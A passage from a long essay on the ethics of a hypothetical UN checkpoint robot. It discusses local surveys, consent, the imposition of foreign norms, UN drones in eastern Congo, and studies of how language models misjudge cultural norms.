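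Supporters often claimed that the teams saved American and civilian lives by improving understanding. CounterPunch, a left-wing magazine that opposed the programme, disputes their account of what the teams did. The foreword to Sims's book, which the US Army War College published, also notes the lack of a strong empirical record. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the programme reduced deaths.

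One of Sims's stories shows what a researcher on the spot can learn. In 2011 a team member, Ryan Evans, was crossing a wheat field in Helmand with British soldiers, who were avoiding the footpaths because of hidden bombs. An Afghan man shouted at them that the British had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies and were now walking through their fields. A questionnaire about local customs would probably have missed this, because two of the visitors' own policies had caused the offence. A robot needs some way to receive complaints that no survey asked about.

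Anthropologists objected to the programme from early on. In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) expressed its disapproval on these grounds:

- In a war zone, researchers could not always make clear that they were anthropologists and not soldiers, so people might not know whom they were talking to.
- The researchers' duties to their military unit could conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied.
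- People could not freely refuse to talk to them, so any consent was doubtful.
- Commanders could use what people said to select targets, either soon afterwards or much later.
- Other anthropologists, and the people *they* studied, could come under suspicion and be in danger.

The board did not object to all work with the armed forces. Days later, a separate commission of the association recognised both opportunities and risks in such work and did "not recommend non-engagement" (Goodman, Price and colleagues, 2007, *AAA Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology with the US Security*). A 2009 report on the programme itself concluded that research that serves military missions in a war, without outside review and in a potentially coercive setting, is no longer "a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" (quoted in CounterPunch, 2010).

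Most of these objections apply to a mission that surveys people in order to program its robot, even though a UN mission is not fighting a counter-insurgency in the way the US Army was and its purpose is to avoid offending people. If interviewers for the courtyard survey wrote down addresses, the mission would have a list of houses where women are often alone. A soldier could misuse the list, an armed group could steal it, and the host army could ask for a copy. Answers about where the herders camp and when they carry rifles would be as useful for planning an attack as for programming the robot to greet them.

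A mission still needs local knowledge. The crew that watched the convoy in Uruzgan endangered people because it did not understand why families travel together before dawn. The anthropologists objected to the conditions under which the army collected its knowledge, and a mission can change many of those conditions. A civilian body, such as a university that both communities trust, could run the survey away from the checkpoint, under an outside ethics committee. Interviewers would tell people that the answers are for the mission's robot, and would keep no record of who refused. The mission would receive general rules ("call out at the gate and wait") but no names, addresses or individual answers. The town would receive the same document so that residents could correct it.

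This arrangement has drawbacks. The engineers could not go back to an unclear interview, and a divided district may not have a university that both communities trust. People would still not be entirely free to refuse, since they know that armed men want the results. But the arrangement makes it much harder to use people's answers about good manners to target them.

### What authority an answer has

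Even a mission with an honest, balanced and safe survey has to decide what the results entitle it to do.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the largest survey about the behaviour of machines, analysed about 40 million decisions about driverless cars by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things. Around the world, people mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

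In 2017, the year before these results appeared, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out some of the choices the website offered. Its guidelines prohibit a car from choosing between victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, but allow manufacturers to program cars in a general way to reduce the number of people injured. The commission and the public could therefore largely agree on reducing the number of victims, but most participants also wanted cars to consider age, which the guidelines forbid.

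The survey had some of the same faults as the courtyard example. Participants volunteered, and many were young, male and university-educated, so the old people who would lose under the popular rule had little say in it. The website also forced people to choose between two groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, found that most people said the car should treat both groups equally when they were given that option. The form of the question may have created much of the apparent demand for discrimination.

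But the commission's position does not depend on these faults. Even if a perfect survey found that 90 per cent of people would have a car kill a 70-year-old to save a 30-year-old, the 70-year-old would have the same claim not to be killed for being old. Participants in the Moral Machine also tended to spare people of higher social status, and hardly anybody would want manufacturers to program that preference into cars because it was popular.

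It would be odd to count the opinions of the German commission, a small group of experts, but not those of millions of people. Awad and colleagues thought that officials who reject a strong public preference should be ready to explain why, though they did not argue that the majority should decide. A mission has less standing to reject public opinion than the commission had, because a German government appointed the commission to advise on rules for Germany, whereas nobody in the market town appointed the mission's engineers. If the engineers reject the results of a survey, they owe the town a better explanation than that their experts disagreed.

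How far a survey can settle a question depends on what happens to the people for whom its answer is wrong. A survey can settle nearly everything about greetings. If 80 per cent of farmers want the robot to greet the eldest first, it should do so, because the rest will be only mildly annoyed. But no level of support could justify turning back a woman because she is travelling alone, since the reasons that protect the 70-year-old also protect her.

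The courtyard lies between these cases, and there a survey can better justify keeping the robot out than letting it in. The finding that 60 per cent of women object is a good reason for the robot to stay outside by default. But if 60 per cent were happy to let it in, the robot would still not be entitled to enter the house of a woman who had said nothing. Similarly, a doctor who knows that nine in ten patients do not mind a student watching an examination still has to ask every patient, because there is no other way to find out who objects.

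A survey also differs from a vote, because voters know that they are making a decision, usually have time to argue about it first, and can reverse it later. Someone who tells an interviewer that a robot "may" enter a courtyard might only be predicting what the neighbours would tolerate, or answering quickly to get back to work. It would be unfair to hold her to that answer six months later, when the robot is at her gate. Explaining how a robot should behave also does not mean agreeing that the mission should bring one.

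The survey can still help the robot decide how to ask permission at the gate. It can show that visitors should call out rather than knock, that a woman's voice from the loudspeaker is less alarming than a man's, and that silence usually means no. If the woman refuses, the robot should leave, unless there is an emergency such as a live shell beside the house. In that case it should tell her about the danger and fetch a person. The software should not treat her refusal as a mistake just because most of her neighbours said yes.

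## What language models assume about other cultures

Even a careful survey will miss some situations the checkpoint robot meets, such as a funeral procession that wants to pass the barrier. Many robots now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to work out what to say and do. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) lists robots that use LLMs to hold conversations, guide people, help in the household and turn written instructions into movement.

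The software in such a robot typically sends the language model a description of the scene, the robot's task and any instructions, and the model returns a sentence to speak or a plan to carry out. The model can apply a local norm about funerals if the mission has supplied one. Otherwise, it relies on patterns in its training text, and its guess about local people determines how the robot treats the mourners.

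### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In a September 2026 paper, Eriksson and colleagues compared such guesses with the survey of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. They asked models to estimate each society's average rating of how appropriate each scenario was. They tested GPT-5 first, then GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models did well within any one society. Across a society's 150 scenarios, their estimates correlated with the survey results at between 0.83 and 0.87 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A robot using one of these models would probably classify laughing as acceptable at a party but not at a funeral.

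The models did much worse at estimating how societies differ. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues divided the spread of each model's estimates across the 90 societies by the spread in the survey, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal variation. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so they made societies look far too similar. Some of the survey's variation is chance, because some societies had few respondents, but removing it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within each society, the models spread the scenarios further apart than people did, so avoiding extreme numbers does not explain the low ratios. On average, the models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, which could make a robot too quick to judge somebody rude.

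A model could underestimate how much societies differ and still rank them correctly from strictest to most relaxed. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by correlating the models' estimates with the survey results across societies for each scenario. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation.

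Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5 averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.16 for arguing, 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. People may write more about other countries' rules on kissing than about their rules on conversation. Talking and arguing, on which GPT-5 scored low, are much more common at a checkpoint than kissing.

Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of a real difference between societies appeared in the models' estimates, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Across 16 societies, with questions in English, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.45. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were an especially clean test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For these two countries alone, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so no model recovered the difference.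 The survey has one average per society, so it can't be used to test whether a model could tell the Ngok Dinka from the Misseriya. It seems unlikely that one could, since there is much less text about either group than about Saudi Arabia.

The models' errors were larger in less developed societies, which is a problem for peacekeeping. The correlation between error and the UN's Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. But people in less developed societies also tended to have more unusual norms and to give the 150 scenarios more similar ratings, and both made the models less accurate. When Eriksson and colleagues accounted for these two factors, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it. Development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated that the analysis cannot fully separate their effects. The explanation matters for improving the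 models, but the farmers at the checkpoint would face the larger error either way.

The models were also poor at identifying how norms had changed over twenty years. Three of the four got the direction of change right in 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 65 per cent. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right in 56 per cent. A mission should therefore not rely on a model to detect when the mission's list of local norms is out of date.

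Eriksson and colleagues did not test stronger models that have appeared since, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, though they used these two to review their drafts. The newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the older GPT-5. That comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not.

### When nobody names a society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming any society. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a very close second.

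Each model's default is its own picture of American norms, which is partly wrong. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how closely their real survey answers matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A robot without local instructions might therefore judge the herders by norms that many Americans do not hold either.

Language models' errors about values do not all go in the same direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, on ten personal dilemmas in ten countries, with the World Values Survey. On average, the models' answers were more individualist than those of the people surveyed, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan they leaned the other way, towards a traditional stereotype that no longer fits what Japanese people say. The individualist lean was stronger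 on marriage and the roles of men and women, but reversed on authority at work. Correcting every answer by the same amount would therefore improve some and make others worse.

A mission also cannot solve the problem simply by choosing a model from a particular country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey answers from three countries and found that none came closest to the population of its own country.

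### Whom a robot would help first

A robot at a busy checkpoint also has to decide whom to deal with first. Ng and Kasneci put nine such dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all since overtaken by stronger models. In one dilemma, a care robot could calm either three dementia patients or one. In others, the choice was between a child and a grandparent, or between a celebrity and an ordinary traveller. The models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Ng and Kasneci used four kinds of prompt and repeated each 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions in total.

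Ng and Kasneci compared the decisions with the Moral Machine survey about driverless cars, in which preferences for saving more people, younger people and people of higher status varied in strength among the four countries. The preference for saving more people was fairly strong in the United States and weakest in Japan of the 117 countries ranked. A model that reflected this difference would choose the larger group more often for the United States than for Japan.

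Each model's score runs from −1, if it orders every pair of countries wrongly, to 1, if it orders every pair correctly. The overall score was 0.09. Mistral Large scored 0.32, and the other three models scored between −0.05 and 0.07. In nearly half of the tests that set many people against few, a model gave the same answers for all four countries.

The choice of model could matter more than the country. In American settings where the two people differed in status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90 per cent of the time. The manufacturer's choice of model could therefore determine, without either person knowing why, whether a chief or a herder went first at the checkpoint.

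The experiment used only one scenario for each combination of dilemma and setting, and the question always named the larger, younger or higher-status side first. To check whether this order mattered, Ng and Kasneci lowered every score by the same small amount, which changed little. But lowering every score equally hardly affects the ranking of countries, so the check cannot rule out an order effect that differs between languages. Another weakness is that the benchmark is about who should die in a crash, and people may feel differently about who should wait. Ng and Kasneci use it only to detect differences and do not argue that robots should put celebrities first wherever people favour them.

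### Treating a person as a stereotype

A model that distinguishes between cultures can go too far and impose a stereotype on individuals. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) calls this "over-culturalizing" and contrasts it with "over-personalizing", where a model accepts whatever one person prefers and ignores the norms of the people around them.

Borah and colleagues gave models situations in which a custom conflicts with a preference. For example, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Five of the six models were small (versions of Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek with 4 to 8 billion parameters), and the sixth was GPT-5.4-mini. Much stronger models exist, although some larger ones the researchers also tried behaved in broadly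 similar ways.

Mistral nearly always followed the custom, even when both people in the story preferred not to. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. The country affected the answers more than anyone's age or gender did. On average, the models allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. A young woman in the market town who wants to answer for herself might therefore get less support from the robot than a woman in Texas making the same request.

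Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in a situation and what people would consider appropriate. Participants agreed with each other least when the situation was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people know the exceptions at home and rely on simpler ideas about places they have never lived in. If foreign officers all agree about what the farmers expect, they may only share the same simple idea. A model that has learned mainly from outsiders' descriptions could repeat it.

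The models often picked the option that most participants had chosen, but they were bad at identifying the situations that divided people. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation with human disagreement, at 0.24. This weakness matters in the courtyard, where 60 per cent of women objected to the robot, because a model that assumes women there object would be wrong about the other 40 per cent.

More capable models may stereotype more. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Qwen and Llama. When given a person's demographic profile, the models that matched people's values better tended to do so by making members of a group too alike. Within a model family, larger models did this more. All seven did it less when given a conversation instead of a profile. This is a reason for the checkpoint robot to rely on what a man says about himself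 before relying on a label such as "herder, male, about 40".

Telling a language model the wrong culture can be worse than telling it none. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old, to describe touches on the arm that would express 12 emotions to Chinese people, Belgians, or people of no stated culture. Ninety participants read the descriptions and guessed the emotions.

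Chinese and Belgian participants each recognised six emotions better than chance in the touches written for their own culture. When Ren and Belpaeme swapped the descriptions, the Belgians recognised one emotion and the Chinese two, and both groups judged more of the touches inappropriate. A third group recognised six emotions in the touches with no stated culture. Stating the right culture therefore brought no obvious gain over stating none, but stating the wrong one did harm. The groups were small and nobody felt a real touch, but when it is unclear which community somebody belongs to, a mission should probably not let its robot guess.

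### Learning from repeated encounters

A robot might do better if it learned local norms from the people it met. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested this with six small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each small model talked to a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia, played by a larger model. The small model's goal was to get something from the character, who would grant it only if the small model had followed a local norm that nobody had explained. Afterwards the larger model scored the small model's conduct as 1, 0 or −1.

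In the most successful version, the learner took notes after each conversation on the norms it had inferred, and received those notes before the next similar conversation. The best learner, Gemma4-E4B, averaged 0.13 without notes and 0.34 with them. Its score for Saudi Arabia rose from 0.15 to 0.35. All six models improved, although both Llama models still averaged slightly below zero. Revising the notes after every remark worked less reliably.

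The gains were smaller in situations the learners had not practised. Gemma4-E4B improved by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B by 0.06, though Qwen3-8B did not improve in Saudi Arabia. Liu and colleagues also tried 15 situations with reversed norms, such as a duty to defer to children instead of elders. Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03. Because no real society has those norms, this small test is the best evidence that the model was learning, not just recalling its training text.

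The method would face two problems at the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues' learners received a score after every conversation, but herders facing riflemen are unlikely to tell the robot that it was rude, and the robot could take their quiet obedience to mean that its manners were fine. A robot that learns on the job also has to offend people to improve. It would be better to let it practise beforehand with local volunteers who are free to criticise it, as in the game that Malle and colleagues proposed for teaching norms to robots.

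### An automatic interpreter for soldiers

The US military has already tried to build software that discovers social norms automatically. In *Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU)* (2021), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, invited proposals for software to help soldiers who speak only one language negotiate abroad. The software would discover norms from unlabelled conversations, recognise emotions across cultures, detect when a discussion was going wrong, and suggest better wording. DARPA wanted it to match human interpreters, eventually run on a smartphone without the internet, and cover about six cultures, beginning with Mandarin speakers.

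DARPA also wanted the software to need "minimal-to-no training data in a local culture". This would suit a force that arrives somewhere at short notice, but Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest how hard it is to achieve. One of DARPA's ideas was to treat negative emotions as possible signs that someone had broken a norm. That might work in a business meeting, but at the checkpoint a trader may look frightened because of the rifles even if the robot has greeted him properly, and an old man may be too polite to show that it has insulted him.

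NIST, the US standards agency that evaluated the systems, lists the programme as running from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 it also invited outside researchers to detect social norms in videos of Mandarin speakers (NIST's *Computational Cultural Understanding Open Evaluation (OpenCCU)* (2023)). *SADAS* (2024) presents a similar assistant for conversations between speakers of two languages. The assistant detects when a norm is broken, estimates the harm done, then suggests a repair and explains it.

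Such an assistant has to know when to interrupt. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), LLMs that mediated conflicts between people from different cultures chose the right moment less than 33 per cent of the time, though training on suitable examples improved their timing. At a checkpoint, a badly timed interruption could escalate a quarrel about a bag.

### What a prompt can and cannot supply

Changing a prompt is the cheapest remedy, since it takes minutes and needs no new training. Several of the studies measured what this achieves.

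| What the prompt contained | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| The country's name | No overall gain: the score for ordering countries was 0.05 with or without it | Ng and Kasneci |
| The country's name and a request to reason step by step | The score fell to −0.08 | Ng and Kasneci |
| The same, plus contrasting examples of local preferences | The score rose to 0.32 | Ng and Kasneci |
| The local language instead of English | The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12 | Eriksson and colleagues |
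| A participant's country, age and gender | Two models came closer to people's answers; the others did not | Borah and colleagues |

The contrasting examples helped most. They stated, for instance, that people in a country often put the larger group first but sometimes the smaller one. Ng and Kasneci wrote these examples to match the survey they used as a benchmark, so the prompt already contained part of the answer. They reply that this cannot be the whole explanation because the gains were too uneven, and GPT-4o did not improve at all. Even so, the result mainly shows that most of the models could use information about local preferences when they were given it.

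Using the local language can make a model seem better adapted to a culture than it is. When Eriksson and colleagues questioned Claude Opus 4.6 about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language, its estimates varied almost twice as much between countries as they did in English, but captured no more of the real differences. An officer who saw the robot behave differently in two languages might think it had adapted to both communities when it had only become less consistent.

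A prompt can therefore pass on what a mission has already learned. It can include the farmers' greeting rule, which group holds it, how many disagree, and an instruction to ask a person before applying a label to them. If neither the training text nor the mission's notes explain what a lowered gaze means among these herders, a prompt cannot supply the answer, and the mission needs local data.

The mission can also use its survey to test the model before deployment. Engineers would ask the model to predict the answers without seeing them, then compare its predictions with what people said, separately for each community. Wherever the model was wrong, they would add the local answer to the robot's instructions and test again with new situations. On subjects where the model kept failing, the robot should call someone who can ask the people concerned instead of guessing.

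## Consent, impartiality and the imposition of foreign norms

Good local manners do not settle whether a mission may make people deal with a robot at all. Even if the mission has surveyed the town, tested its language model and corrected the robot's instructions, people on the road will meet a machine they did not ask for. A farmer may think its greeting is perfect and still object to having to answer it.

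### When people cannot walk away

Norm imposition means making people live by norms they did not choose and cannot effectively refuse. A robot in a shopping centre might require shoppers to say "please" before it gives directions, but a shopper who dislikes this can read the map or go to another shop. A trader who dislikes the checkpoint robot can refuse to deal with it in theory, but not effectively, because she has to sell her tomatoes in the town. If the next road in is 12 kilometres longer, avoiding the robot adds about three hours on foot, and the soldiers may wonder why she went that way.

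How much a robot imposes norms depends on how hard it is to avoid rather than on the kind of place it is in. A robot in a district's only pharmacy could impose norms as a checkpoint does, while a patrol robot that people can avoid by crossing the street imposes very little.

Norm imposition differs from ordinary lawmaking, although the definition may seem to cover both. A driver who voted against a speed limit still has to obey it, but she had a vote and can campaign for a different limit. Nobody in the market town can vote out the mission's engineers. Norm imposition needs a justification, but it may well have one. When the robot lifts the barrier for a woman travelling alone, the mission rightly imposes a norm on the man who wanted her sent back.

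Soldiers at the same checkpoint would also impose norms by stopping people and opening bags, so the fair comparison is between a checkpoint with the robot and one without it. A soldier may notice that an old woman is deaf and wave her on, or let a herder explain himself in gestures. A robot that applies one rule to everybody protects people from a soldier's moods, but it also removes exceptions like these, which make a foreign rule bearable.

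### Imposition that nobody intended

Machines would probably impose foreign norms mostly by accident. Suppose an engineer has to choose how long a robot waits for an answer before it reports someone as unresponsive. The engineer has no opinion about how old men should speak and picks ten seconds, which worked well with the company's own staff. In the town, an old man who thinks it undignified to answer a stranger quickly now has to hurry or face the soldiers.

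The UN would have good reasons to order the same robot for all its missions, because a single model is cheaper to repair and easier to train soldiers on. But this would also spread its designers' choices to every mission. A timing setting that somebody chose quickly could then set the pace of conversation at checkpoints in several countries, and each mission would need a reason, a budget and an engineer to change it.

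People also adjust their behaviour to suit the machine, as Coggins and Steinert warned. If it raises an alarm at covered faces, women may start uncovering theirs before they reach the barrier. Once mothers scold their daughters for forgetting, the machine's requirement has become a local norm. If alarms fall from 40 a day to five, the engineers may conclude that the robot has learned the town's customs, when in fact people have changed their behaviour to avoid setting it off. A mission could check by having local observers compare how people behave on days when the robot is on and days when it is off, and by asking people what they have stopped doing because of it.

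### Whose consent counts

UN missions already need consent, but they seek it from governments and other parties to the conflict. *Peacekeepers in the Sky* (Puig Larrauri and Meier, 2015), a study of unarmed UN drones, reports that most UN discussions of consent to drones concern whether a state agrees to their use on its territory. It also describes a review of more than 50 documents on humanitarian drones, in which one of the three main concerns was the consent of the people the drones were watching.

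A government's consent matters because it gives the mission a legal basis and, if the government is elected, some of the people's authority. Its consent is worth much less to people it neglects or is fighting. In the market town, the host state wants the robot to watch one group most closely, and it can hardly consent to this on that group's behalf. Challenges Forum's *2025 Key Takeaways* (2025), from a conference on peace operations in Accra, warns that host countries "are not monolithic" and that missions must not become instruments for preserving a regime. It also recommends treating host countries as co-architects of a mission's strategy, which could increase the risk of missions helping to preserve a regime if only ministers speak for the country.

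The strongest case against requiring civilians' consent comes from Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy. They treat consent as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. People object more to secondhand smoke than to smoking, even if the risk is smaller, because the passive smoker did not choose it. Lin and colleagues accept that civilians "clearly did not consent" to a military robot. They nevertheless conclude that neither consent nor informed consent appears to be morally required, for these reasons:

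- The laws of war require armies to try to minimise harm to civilians, but not to tell them exactly how much risk they face.
- Explaining the danger to an enemy's civilians could itself look like an act of terrorism.
- Robots might reduce the risk to civilians if engineers program them well.

Lin and colleagues would accept a robot once extensive tests, beginning in places without people, showed that its mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. They want evidence and experts to determine which risks are acceptable. They argue that if each person decided for themselves, nobody could defend exposing civilians to risks those civilians had not chosen.

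This reasoning suits a battle better than a checkpoint. An army has reason to surprise its enemy, but a mission gains little by surprising the people it has come to protect. The argument also concerns deaths and injuries, which testers can count. A test in an empty hangar cannot show whether a search humiliates the owner of the bag, who is the best judge of that. Lin and colleagues ask whether robots might affront "cherished traditions", but they suspect that such worries commit the slippery slope fallacy unless somebody gives more detail. People who pass through the checkpoint every week could provide plenty of that detail.

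Still, a mission could not get everyone's full consent. One person's refusal cannot close the road to several hundred others, people facing rifles may agree to anything, and a survey cannot replace the consent of the person at the barrier.

Puig Larrauri and Meier borrow a more practical approach from the Engine Room, an organisation that has written about consent and data. The Engine Room distinguishes informed consent from simple consent, which people give with limited information, and from coerced consent, where they have no real choice. The accompanying rule is that the weaker the consent, the stricter the other controls should be. This is sensible, even if many philosophers would say that coerced consent is not consent at all. The controls include outside review, limits on how the mission uses data and how long it keeps them, public explanations, and penalties for violations. Nearly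 all consent at the checkpoint would be coerced, so the mission would need all of these controls.

### When people are fighting over whose norms prevail

In an ordinary foreign town, a robot that adopts local customs does little harm, even if it does so clumsily. In a civil war, the parties may be fighting over whose customs, courts or language should prevail, and a robot that adopts one group's customs can make the mission look partial. The robot has to choose which language to speak first and which name for the town to show on its screen, and the checkpoint may close on one community's day of rest but not on another's.

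Who belongs to "the host community" can itself be disputed. In Abyei, the Ngok Dinka and the Misseriya have disagreed about whether the seasonal Misseriya herders count as residents entitled to vote on the area's future. A mission that programmed its robot to follow "the residents' norms" would already have taken a position in that dispute.

Treating each person by the norms of their own community seems fairer, but the robot would first have to identify that community. Puig Larrauri and Meier warn that armed groups can use information about the ethnic make-up of an area to choose targets. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks picked out victims by the ethnic group printed on their identity cards. A checkpoint robot that sorts people by ethnic group to greet them properly would create a similar record. It should instead offer everyone the same choices, such as a search by a woman or a few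 minutes to wait for a relative, and not record anyone's group.

The best argument for choosing the soldiers' drill, or any foreign norm, is that it belongs to neither side. This argument works for some purposes. Numbered tickets for the queue may offend nobody, even if no one in the district has used them before. But a rule that treats everyone alike can still burden one side more. A ban on knives hardly affects the farmers, while the herders have to give up something they use every day. Before treating a foreign rule as neutral, the mission should work out whom it will inconvenience and ask both communities whether they accept it. Peace conferences like those in Abyei would be a natural place to ask.

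### The liberal peace debate

Scholars have long debated a much larger case, whether peace missions impose foreign norms. After the Cold War, missions increasingly promoted elections, markets, human rights and Western-style state institutions, in the belief that these would make peace last. Critics call this model the "liberal peace". In 2002 the political scientist Roland Paris compared it with the colonial "civilising mission" because it spread the standards of powerful liberal states to poorer countries. Paris did not want missions to stop, and later defended a reformed version of them.

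Séverine Autesserre, another political scientist, studies how the people who work in missions think and live. In *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), she argued that diplomats and UN staff saw the violence there mainly as a national and regional problem, so they put great effort into elections and neglected the local disputes over land and power that kept people fighting. In *Peaceland* (2014), she described foreign peacebuilders who live apart from local people, move on quickly, and value technical expertise above knowledge of the place. She thought these habits made their work less effective and caused resentment.

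A checkpoint robot could easily become another of the habits Autesserre criticises. It brings in technical expertise from elsewhere and lets soldiers stand thirty metres further from the people they are supposed to understand. Her criticism applies even if the robot is very polite, because if the farmers and herders are fighting over a well, better greetings on the road will do little to resolve the dispute.

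Defenders of peace missions can reply that some norms are worth promoting and that missions promote them openly. In Resolution 1325, adopted in 2000, the Security Council called for a larger role for women in peace processes and better protection of women and girls in war. Other resolutions cover child soldiers and the protection of civilians. The Council publishes these resolutions, so a host government can read them before it agrees to a mission, and local women's groups can quote them to both the government and the mission.

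This is a good reply. The people in the town had no vote in the Council, where five states hold a veto, but they can at least find out what the mission stands for and argue with it. But the reply justifies only what the mandate covers. A mission with a mandate to promote women's participation can defend a robot that lets women answer for themselves. No resolution requires an old man to answer within ten seconds or a girl to uncover her face for a camera. For each setting that departs from local custom, the mission should be able to name the part of its mandate or of human rights law that supports it. If it can't, the setting only reflects a habit of the designers or the soldiers, and the mission should change it on request.

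### Drones over eastern Congo

The UN's surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how differently states and residents can take part in such a decision. In November 2012 the rebel group M23 captured the city of Goma despite the thousands of peacekeepers in the region. The UN's head of peacekeeping, Hervé Ladsous, then asked the Security Council to accept three unarmed drones for the eastern border.

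Neighbouring governments had their own stake in what the drones might record. A UN report had accused Rwanda of sending weapons and troops to M23, which Rwanda denied. Reuters' *Rwanda opposes use of drones by the UN in eastern Congo* (2013) reports that Rwanda, which then had a seat on the Council, opposed the drones until their use had been fully assessed. Its deputy ambassador said that Africa should not "become a laboratory for intelligence devices from overseas". *Kinshasa, Kampala back UN plan for eastern Congo drones* (de Ryhove, 2013) reports that Congo's government welcomed the plan. Uganda, also accused of helping M23, agreed on condition that the drones only gathered intelligence and respected sovereignty.

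China, Russia, Pakistan and Guatemala also raised concerns (Apuuli, 2014, *The Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (Drones) in United Nations Peacekeeping*). President Paul Kagame soon dropped Rwanda's objection and said that the UN could go ahead if it thought the drones would help achieve peace. Security Council members eventually took note of a "trial use", case by case, while UN bodies continued to consider the legal, financial and technical implications (Khan, 2013, *Letter dated 22 January 2013 from the President of the Security Council*). In December 2013, Ladsous attended the launch in Goma and said that the UN needed such tools to carry out its mandate (UN News, 2013, *UN launches unmanned surveillance aircraft to better protect civilians*).

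The worries of four governments reached the Council, along with Rwanda's objection and Uganda's conditions, but all of these came from states. Rwanda may have objected mainly because it did not want anyone filming its border, but its complaint about a laboratory was a fair one to make on behalf of people who had no seat in the Council. Those people also had some reason to worry about safety. In 2006, Belgian troops supporting an earlier UN mission flew drones in Congo. Somebody shot one down, and another crashed in Kinshasa, killing one person and injuring several.

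Residents noticed the new drones. *The Democratic Republic of the Congo Serves as a Testing Ground* (2018), an article in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, reports that the mission, MONUSCO, flew them "unmuffled" so that people on the ground could hear the buzzing. Martin Kobler, who had led the mission, spoke of their "psychological effect". Between May 2014 and January 2015, 438 fighters from a Hutu armed group surrendered, and the mission's leaders partly credited the drones. But MONUSCO described the drones on its website as "silent observers".

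The drones' noise was a default setting that affected everyone underneath, including farmers as well as the fighters the mission wanted to frighten. A UN official in Goma told Puig Larrauri and Meier that local people called the drones "lawnmowers", which suggests annoyance or amusement more than terror. Quiet drones might have been worse, because people might have become more afraid if they learned that the UN could watch them unnoticed. Neither setting was neutral, and residents could have told the mission which they preferred.

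In July 2014 the North Kivu Chef de Mission forum, a group of international aid agencies, rejected the mission's offer to share its drones for aid work except as a last resort. The forum's *Joint INGO position on humanitarian use of UAVs* says that the mission had not explained the drones' role to the population and that residents mostly associated them with the mission's soldiers. The agencies feared that armed groups and residents would start to see aid workers as part of the military too. World Vision, a member of the group, said that the communities it worked with were "unaware or unclear" about when and why the mission flew the drones.

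The agencies admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, and they had an interest in protecting their own access. But residents who thought the drones were military equipment were mostly right. A civilian office controlled the drones, but the mission's military side used them most, according to the agencies.

The drones probably did some good. Puig Larrauri and Meier mention a case in which peacekeepers sent boats and saved many passengers from drowning, and they doubt that most people in a war zone mind a drone filming fighters. But people may worry about everything else it films. Karlsrud and Rosén, who think drones can help missions protect civilians, compare this problem to that of security cameras, which record passers-by as well as criminals (*In the Eye of the Beholder?*, 2013).

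The drones are harder to credit with defeating M23, because Apuuli notes that the UN had apparently not yet deployed any when the offensive began. Yet Rwanda and Uganda reportedly held back from helping the rebels in late 2013 because they feared that drones would catch them. If these reports are true, the expectation of being watched was enough to change how two governments behaved, and it could presumably change how villagers behave too.

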